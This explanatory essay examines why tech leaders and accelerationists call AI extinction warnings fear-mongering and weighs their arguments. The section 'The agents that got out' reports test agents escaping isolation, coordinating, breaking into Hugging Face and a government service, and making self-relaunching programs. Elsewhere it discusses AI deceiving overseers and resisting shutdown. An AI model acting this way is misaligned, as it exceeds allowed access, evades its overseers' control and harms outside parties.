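# Why tech leaders and accelerationists call AI extinction warnings harmful fear-mongering

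## Who calls the warnings fear-mongering, and why do they think the danger is not real?

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Since 2023, some technology investors, executives and researchers have called such warnings fear-mongering, which means spreading unfounded or exaggerated fear, often for gain. Their usual term for someone who thinks extinction from AI is likely enough to demand action is "doomer", which is generally derogatory.

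### The warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks used in today's AI. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when the statement was published, and no leader of Meta signed it.

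The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called their safety work too weak for the pressure on it, but not fake. He argued that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

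The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend, and Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for doing this with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The two were not isolated, since more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026).

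Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several disasters that people warn about: criminals or states using AI to make biological weapons, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow.

### The critics

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A week after the 2023 statement, he published an essay that set out most of the case against it. LeCun has since left Meta and chairs AMI Labs, which builds "world models" for industry. These systems are designed to predict how their surroundings will behave, and he offers them as an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. While still at Meta, he conceded in TIME's *Yann LeCun* interview that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent".

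Andrew Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the course company Coursera, and now runs AI Fund, which builds and backs AI start-ups. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement begun in 2022 that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, also founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. Jensen Huang, the most prominent critic of 2026, heads Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Rapid AI development helps Nvidia sell chips, but Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that more spending on protection against rogue AI would also raise demand for them.

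The charge also comes from academia. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at the French public research institute Inria, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026).

Those who call the warnings fear-mongering claim that the danger is not real, that many who warn of it are deluded or self-interested, and that the warnings do harm. LeCun made all three claims in one conversation with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, called Amodei "completely deluded", and described such talk from Amodei and Altman as "incredibly destructive for everybody". The charge depends mostly on the first claim, because a warning about a real danger may frighten people, and even enrich the person who gives it, without being fear-mongering.

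President Donald Trump sided with the critics in September 2026, posting that AI "destroying Humanity" is "a HOAX". By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported that month.

### Can a program want anything?

Andreessen (2023) calls the fear of a murderous AI a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to, while AI is mathematics and code, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

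LeCun makes a subtler argument that allows for very intelligent machines. He told TIME that intelligence and the desire to take over do not go together, even among humans. He argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, and that solitary animals such as orangutans lack it despite being intelligent.

The reply is that a system can pursue a goal without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it picks the moves that lead to a win and takes its opponent's queen on the way. Safety depends on which outcomes a system steers towards and how well it steers. Hinton goes further and holds that powerful AI will inevitably develop goals such as survival and control, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*. The usual reasoning behind that view doesn't assume any instinct.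 A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, and access to money or computers helps with almost any task. "Inevitably" is stronger than this reasoning supports, since training might remove such tendencies or never produce them. But the reasoning does rebut the toaster comparison, and it shows that the orangutan comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI could resist shutdown without any desire for power.

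In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs points out another problem, which he calls a bait and switch. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he describes AI as only code. The complaint is fair, because code that can act patiently without having patience can also act destructively without having malice.

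### Vague scenarios and guessed odds

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and says believers mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen.

Ng came to a similar view in 2023 after asking people who worried about extinction how it would happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon. Others described an AI wiping people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he called these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, but that he also could not prove that radio waves leaking from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us. He still held this view in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science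 fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

Ng is right that nobody should have to prove a negative, since no technology could pass that test. But failing to prove that something is safe differs from having no evidence that it is dangerous. The comparison with aliens works because no one has seen any trace of them, whereas the feared routes to an AI catastrophe have early stages that people can look for. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, deceives its testers, or breaks out of an isolated computer, and how much it speeds up AI research. If ever stronger models kept failing at these tasks, that would count against the warnings, which partly answers Andreessen's demand to know what would falsify them. No test covers the last stage, from losing control of some systems to the death of everyone,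 so Ng's complaint of vagueness still holds there.

Andreessen's appeal to history is weaker. He argues that every important technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, set off a moral panic, a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. He cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects such alarms, but admits that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. Because the archive is a collection of false alarms, it cannot be used to estimate how often alarms are false. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's bad effects and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

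When asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster, Huang replied that it is "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist does not make it scientific. Hinton more or less agrees. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told CNN in August that such figures amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise odds. Sources also differ on what the estimate refers to. Scribner describes it as societal collapse and Axios as human extinction, while Hinton, in an interview quoted by Fortune, said that AI will "take over". In that interview he offered a much looser claim as common ground among experts, that the probability is very likely above 1% and below 99%.

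| Person | Odds | Of what | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Stanciuc |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI takes over | none given | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Andrew Ng | about 1 in 10 million | AI causes human extinction | a century | Constantin |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | the end of the world | by 2030 | Hong |

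Huang's objection applies to the lowest estimates in the table as much as to the highest. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times Ng's, even though it covers a period a tenth as long, and there is no record of past cases from which anyone could derive either figure. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is a good reason to distrust the 10%, but it doesn't support a figure near zero, which someone would need to know a great deal to justify.

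Huang's zero is also narrower than it sounds, because he was answering Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, also dismisses extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he insists that AI has many real risks and is already doing harm. Huang did go further in July, when he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". He still describes AI safety as "paramount" and wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than theoretical harm. That rule is sensible for most products, but it can't protect against extinction, because nobody would be left to regulate afterward.

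### Weak systems, slow progress and safe jets

LeCun makes the most technical argument against alarm, based on what present systems cannot do. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text. LeCun told TIME that making them bigger and feeding them more data would not produce human intelligence, and Fortune (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that they would never reach it. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) says that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it only reproduces knowledge that people have already built up.

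Those two exceptions matter a great deal because a system needs skill with software to break into computers and to help build its successors. Axios lists hacking and speeding up AI research among the areas where AI advanced sharply in the year to September 2026. An AI that understands little about the physical world could still do immense damage through machines that people depend on.

The critics also disagree about how capable AI is. Andreessen thinks it is quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever made, and expects it to help every scientist and every leader. LeCun grants that today's models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but thinks the companies building them are suffering from "a bit of a delusion", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. If Andreessen is right about AI's powers, its weakness cannot be what keeps people safe. LeCun's own company,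 AMI Labs, exists to overcome the limits he describes, so if it succeeds, he will need a different reason for calm. A low opinion of current systems also does not settle whether the danger is real. Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement, said at Davos that they are "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

LeCun also told his Seoul audience that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, long shared the expectation of fairly gradual progress. In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board and safety committee, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). One expert's change of mind proves little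 about the pace of AI, but it does show that a person can believe in gradual progress and still fear where it leads, especially if competition between companies leaves little time to react at each step.

LeCun's remaining argument compares the engineering of AI with that of passenger jets. He says engineers spent decades making jets reliable and didn't load a thousand people onto the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Anyone, he argues, can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could fail without being able to design a reliable one. He proposes to make AI safe by hard-wiring its objectives so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He says writing those guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

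In a note on this passage, TIME's editors pointed out that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry could survive those failures and learn from them. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and those who warn of extinction is about whether early AI failures will be small, as he expects, or could leave nobody alive to learn from them, as they fear. LeCun's design is also still a proposal. He told TIME that the problem is one "we haven't even begun to solve", since nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. The comparison to law is only partly reassuring, because people often break laws.

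### The agents that got out

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed incidents that bear on Andreessen's phrase "controlled by people". They involved agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In July OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking exercise. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and assigned work to one another. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that relaunched themselves after deletion. In June another OpenAI agent had gained non-public access to an Australian government service that reports health statistics. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its Claude models during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the Internet.

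LeCun blames all this on bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Several computer security specialists tend to agree. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits as saying that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", though he would not predict the future. Nvidia said that its new safety software could have stopped the Hugging Face breach.

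The accounts partly support LeCun, because the agents were working on tasks that people had set and nothing in the reports suggests that any of them aimed to hurt anyone. A break-in during a hacking test is far from human extinction, and those who call it an early tremor, as Coxon and Hubinger do, are extrapolating.

The claim that the systems did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is harder to defend. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and by The Batch's account some of them risked failing their own assignments to help the group. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it said that the faulty set-ups had given the models the opportunity, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to take it. So people owned these systems but for a while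 did not control them, even though the machines had not come alive. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable", and he may be right. But he also says that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and his confidence depends on those same labs doing careful engineering.

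## Are the people who warn deluded or self-interested?

Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary has to explain why so many well-informed people warn of it, including people who build the technology. The critics explain the warnings as self-interest or delusion, and Andreessen used both explanations in his 2023 essay. Shin (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

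### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen begins with his claim that every important technology sets off a moral panic. He says such a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern, which makes it harder to deal with serious problems. To explain who gains, he uses an idea from economics. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws closing liquor shops on Sundays suited both Baptists, who objected to drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally and had no legal competition that day. Andreessen applies the idea to national Prohibition in the 1920s and then to AI.

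His Baptists are true believers. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and by open models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks the bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should restrain.

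Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the law and are now much larger. The growth is real, but he doesn't show that the law caused it. Part of it came from mergers during the crisis, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Washington Mutual in 2008. The big banks also fought much of Dodd-Frank, which suggests they didn't expect to benefit from it.

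Andreessen adds that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". His theory is therefore about who ends up writing the law, and it would still hold if AI were about to kill everyone.

Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover people paid by universities, think tanks and activist groups to "foster AI panic". When Alan Jacobs followed Andreessen's link for universities, he found Stanford researchers who had started a project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In his notes on the essay, Jacobs writes that, as far as he can tell, Andreessen's description of them is "a plain old lie".

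### Guilt, salaries and a cult

Andreessen says he would not normally question people's motives, but makes an exception because he finds the believers' position so extreme. He thinks those who build or fund AI while warning about it are boasting. He borrows the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen advises watching what such people do, since they carry on building. Their actions don't match their words, but vanity is not the only possible cause. Coxon blamed competition between the companies.

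Andreessen says that others who warn about AI, such as AI safety experts and AI ethicists, are "paid to be doomers". A salary can bias a person. But someone who is already worried has good reason to take a job in AI safety, so the field would be full of worried people even if the pay had never changed anyone's mind.

His last explanation is that AI risk has become a cult, and he says California produces thousands of cults like it. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts AI into it phrase by phrase.

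| Wikipedia's definition | Andreessen's match |
|---|---|
| A movement expects a fundamental transformation of society | "AI risk doomers" expect the arrival of AI |
| Everything will be different afterwards | Utopia, dystopia or the end of the world |
| Only dramatic events can change the world | Bans on AI, airstrikes on data centres, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI |
| A disaster or battle is coming | The AI apocalypse, or its prevention |
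| A purified world follows | Bans on AI |
| Believers receive a reward | Others admit that they were right all along |

The match is loose. Andreessen uses bans on AI as both the dramatic event and the purified world. The definition also says that a devout group will bring about the change or survive it, but Andreessen adds nothing to that part. An AI that killed everyone would leave no such group alive. The first two rows also fit Andreessen himself, who expects AI to transform society and perhaps to save the world.

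Jacobs objects that shouting about cults when the question is whether AI will kill us "is not to respond to the question at all", even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He also complains that Andreessen treats Eliezer Yudkowsky as typical of AI's critics, when Yudkowsky is among the most extreme. Yudkowsky, a writer, has said that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres.

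The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) makes a more detailed case in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. He describes the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking whose members now work throughout AI safety. In December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for the community's winter ceremony, with a choir of 28, readings, and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organiser told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan calls the rationalists a social scene, not a secret society, and says their friendships, funding and romances span the organisations that ask for the public's trust on AI.

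His evidence mainly weakens arguments that rely on the number of safety researchers who are alarmed. If a hundred worried people took their views from the same essays and friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. His evidence does less to explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried, since they made their careers in mainstream neural-network research and became prominent for warning about AI only in 2023.

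### How fear could shut out competitors

In an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, quoted by Business Insider, Ng said that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He said this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists".

The mechanism starts with fear of extinction, which leads politicians to require a licence, or heavy reporting, from anyone who builds a large model. Meeting those requirements takes lawyers, auditors and tests. Much of that cost is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one. Suppose compliance cost $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend all of it. The large company loses a little money and gains a market with fewer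 rivals. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls this a way to "pull up the ladder".

Licensing is even harder for developers who give their models away, because they have no sales to cover the cost of a licence. They also can't control what strangers do with their copies, so they can promise a regulator little. LeCun made the same complaint in October 2023, when Meta, his employer, was giving its Llama models away. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control AI, and with it people's "entire digital diet".

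SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) includes two replies to Ng. Hinton wrote that his leaving Google to speak freely about the danger did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. Elon Musk, who runs his own AI company, answered that the risk lay in computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If Musk is right, a law could cover only those clusters.

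Ng dislikes that solution too. He told the Senate forum that regulating AI models by size makes as little sense as regulating electric motors by horsepower, since a motor of any size can go into a dangerous medical device. He would regulate uses, such as medicine and lending, and demand more of a product with 100 million users than of one with 100. This would spare start-ups most of the fixed cost. But it would also leave powerful models largely unregulated during testing, when they can already do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

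Ng returned to motives a year later in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that fear can burden a company's rivals, excite its investors and win it free attention. It also lets executives and legislators pose as saviours, and it creates customers for people who sell help with legal compliance. He also described a gradual drift in which people make mild statements, receive praise, make stronger ones and then feel bound to stay consistent, none of which requires lying. Ng warned that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and said he therefore tries to argue about the effects of policies. He was less cautious in 2023, when he claimed that companies were "creating fear" because they disliked competition.

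### The charge reaches the White House

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

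Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025) notes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that treating safety as one company's commercial tactic is "a convenient line for the accelerationists".

In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks argues that calling Chinese open models tainted by stolen intellectual property would cripple American start-ups that build on them, such as the coding company Cursor. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to the companies' wish for an antitrust exemption, which he said they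 wanted "so you can form a cartel".

That suspicion is reasonable, since antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit production. But the request would also make sense for companies that sincerely feared a race, because none of them could safely stop alone and a joint agreement to stop might be illegal.

Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang told CBS the warnings made no sense coming from the people who build AI, so those people must have "ulterior reasons". He immediately added, "I don't know what their motives are." His argument assumes that the danger is unreal, which is what it needs to prove. Someone who believed in the danger would need no hidden reason to mention it.

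Huang also said the companies were asking for relief from existing laws, not for new ones. The antitrust request partly supports his claim. But Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators check AI companies against common safety standards, which would be a new burden.

### Doom as advertising

A separate claim is that talk of doom sells the product, whether or not it changes the law. Ng reasons in his letter that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, develops this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and says investors want to hear that they are buying the most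 powerful technology in history.

Serazio says that the warnings work as advertising, "intentional or not", and that the risk may also be real. He therefore accuses nobody of lying and doesn't dispute the danger. But he doesn't show that a warning ever raised a company's valuation or won it a customer. In his own study of more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that the companies prefer to sell convenience when they pay for advertising.

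AI companies that warn of extinction can also lose public goodwill. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who says the industry underestimated how much the public despises AI systems from companies that say their products will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". A warning might impress investors and repel voters, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

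### What the companies did when laws came up

If companies spread fear to win regulation, they should support proposed safety laws. They had the chance in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. A start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have been exempt.

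Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that softened it, got several of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

LeCun had accused the AI chiefs of OpenAI and Google of seeking regulatory capture, but both companies lobbied against the best-known AI safety bill in the country. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, and a cynic could say it hoped to write them. Still, the companies' behaviour looks more like ordinary dislike of regulation than an attempt to get it.

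Defenders of open models argued that the bill could hurt start-ups despite its exemptions, because start-ups build on models that large companies give away, and a company that feared lawsuits over strangers' misuse might stop releasing them. This is a real drawback, though it would have affected Meta first, which is a large company.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and Anthropic endorsed it. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Start-ups therefore avoid most of the fixed cost that Ng's mechanism depends on.

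The evidence against Anthropic grew stronger in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would test the models, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

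People who share Anthropic's stated fears attacked its draft AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than a rival, the FRONTIER Act, and that it arguably makes a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim says the bill reads as if the company's business interests had won. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

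Sacks had the opposite complaint. The draft applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he predicted that this threshold would eventually cover start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Both complaints can be true, and together they describe a rule that the leading company can tolerate and that later burdens its rivals, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. The draft is good evidence that commercial interest shapes what Anthropic asks for, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger. A company that believed in the danger and also wanted to make money might write much the same bill.

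Some supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### Political money on both sides

The critics also have commercial interests, and they have spent heavily to advance them. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. The network had $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI figures and others, and aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wants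 light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a connected non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary there in June 2026. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

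OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, even though its chief executive, Altman, signed the 2023 extinction statement. If the capture theory were right, OpenAI's leaders would be paying for tougher rules, but Brockman paid to prevent them. In the Bores race, however, the side that warns of danger outspent the side that calls the warnings overblown, so neither side can claim to be short of money.

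Disconnect questions Andreessen's own motives, noting that his firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. By his own test, he resembles a bootlegger who profits if regulation fails.

### What a motive can show

A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. That profit is a reason to check the company's figures on house fires, but it doesn't make them false. Similarly, when someone who warns about AI reports a test that others can repeat, or a break-in that the victim confirms, their motives hardly matter.

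Motives matter more when the public has to take someone's word. The odds of extinction are guesses, and outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so it makes sense to discount a guess from anyone who gains by it. But that applies to Huang's 0% as well as Amodei's 25%. Discounting both leaves open how likely extinction is, and gives more weight to the views of people with little to gain.

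Hinton left Google before he spoke out. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if talk of doom lifts the whole industry, though he would lose if the slowdown he wants made those shares less valuable. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

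## What do accelerationists say is lost when fear slows AI?

Accelerationists say that even sincere warnings about AI do damage by delaying things people need, and that people will die waiting for cures that fear has postponed. Effective accelerationists go furthest, because they think the universe itself tends towards growth in intelligence.

### Serving the "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He then worked at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and chose a pun on the name of Amazon's founder so that people would connect him with Amazon. The name e/acc is a retort to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research.

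*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the movement's founders Jezos and bayeslord (2022), starts from physics. Living things survive by capturing free energy, which is energy available to do work, and turning it into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter can rearrange itself to do this better. The founders conclude from his work that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They argue that life replicates because more copies capture more energy, and that intelligence helps it find new sources. They also call capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to where they are most useful. The movement therefore "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'" towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

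The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form:

P(change) / P(reversal) = e^(W/kT)

Here W is the energy that a change wastes, T is the temperature and k is a constant. A change that wastes a lot of energy is very unlikely to run backwards, which is why broken eggs don't mend. But the theorem compares a change with its own reversal and does not rank different futures, so it gives no reason to expect a civilisation among the stars rather than a dead planet. A forest fire also turns free energy into heat, faster than the living forest did.

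Even if the physics were right, a natural tendency would not oblige anyone to further it. Medicine exists to resist some of these tendencies. A reader commenting below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back.

The founders' second, better argument applies a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to companies, technologies and laws. The theorem holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more. The founders argue that regulators reduce variety and so slow improvement. They would rather let markets find uses for a new technology, an approach they call "much better than fear-mongering".

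But selection only works if something survives the failures. The physicist Stephen Hsu raised this with Verdon in a 2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variety if they could make the very worst outcomes as unlikely as possible. Verdon answered that nobody can do this without losing breakthroughs, which come from the same extremes. Yet drug trials and aircraft certification routinely make the worst outcomes less likely, and they slow invention without ending it.

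### Who else believes this?

The founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds don't have to run on living cells. They expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. When Hsu asked about people who don't want humans to disappear, Verdon said he hoped for a "symbiotic" outcome, with some people merging with machines and others redesigning their genes. He also expects some machines to develop entirely apart from humans. His slogan is "accelerate or die". None of this rebuts a warning that AI could replace humanity, and some of it sounds like agreement.

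Marc Andreessen is an ally with a different philosophy. The Irish Times (2023) reported that he and Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator put the "e/acc" tag on their profiles in 2023. That October, Andreessen put Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). But he argues from markets rather than thermodynamics, and he envisions a future where people stay in charge. "All the machines work for us," he writes, and he looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more.

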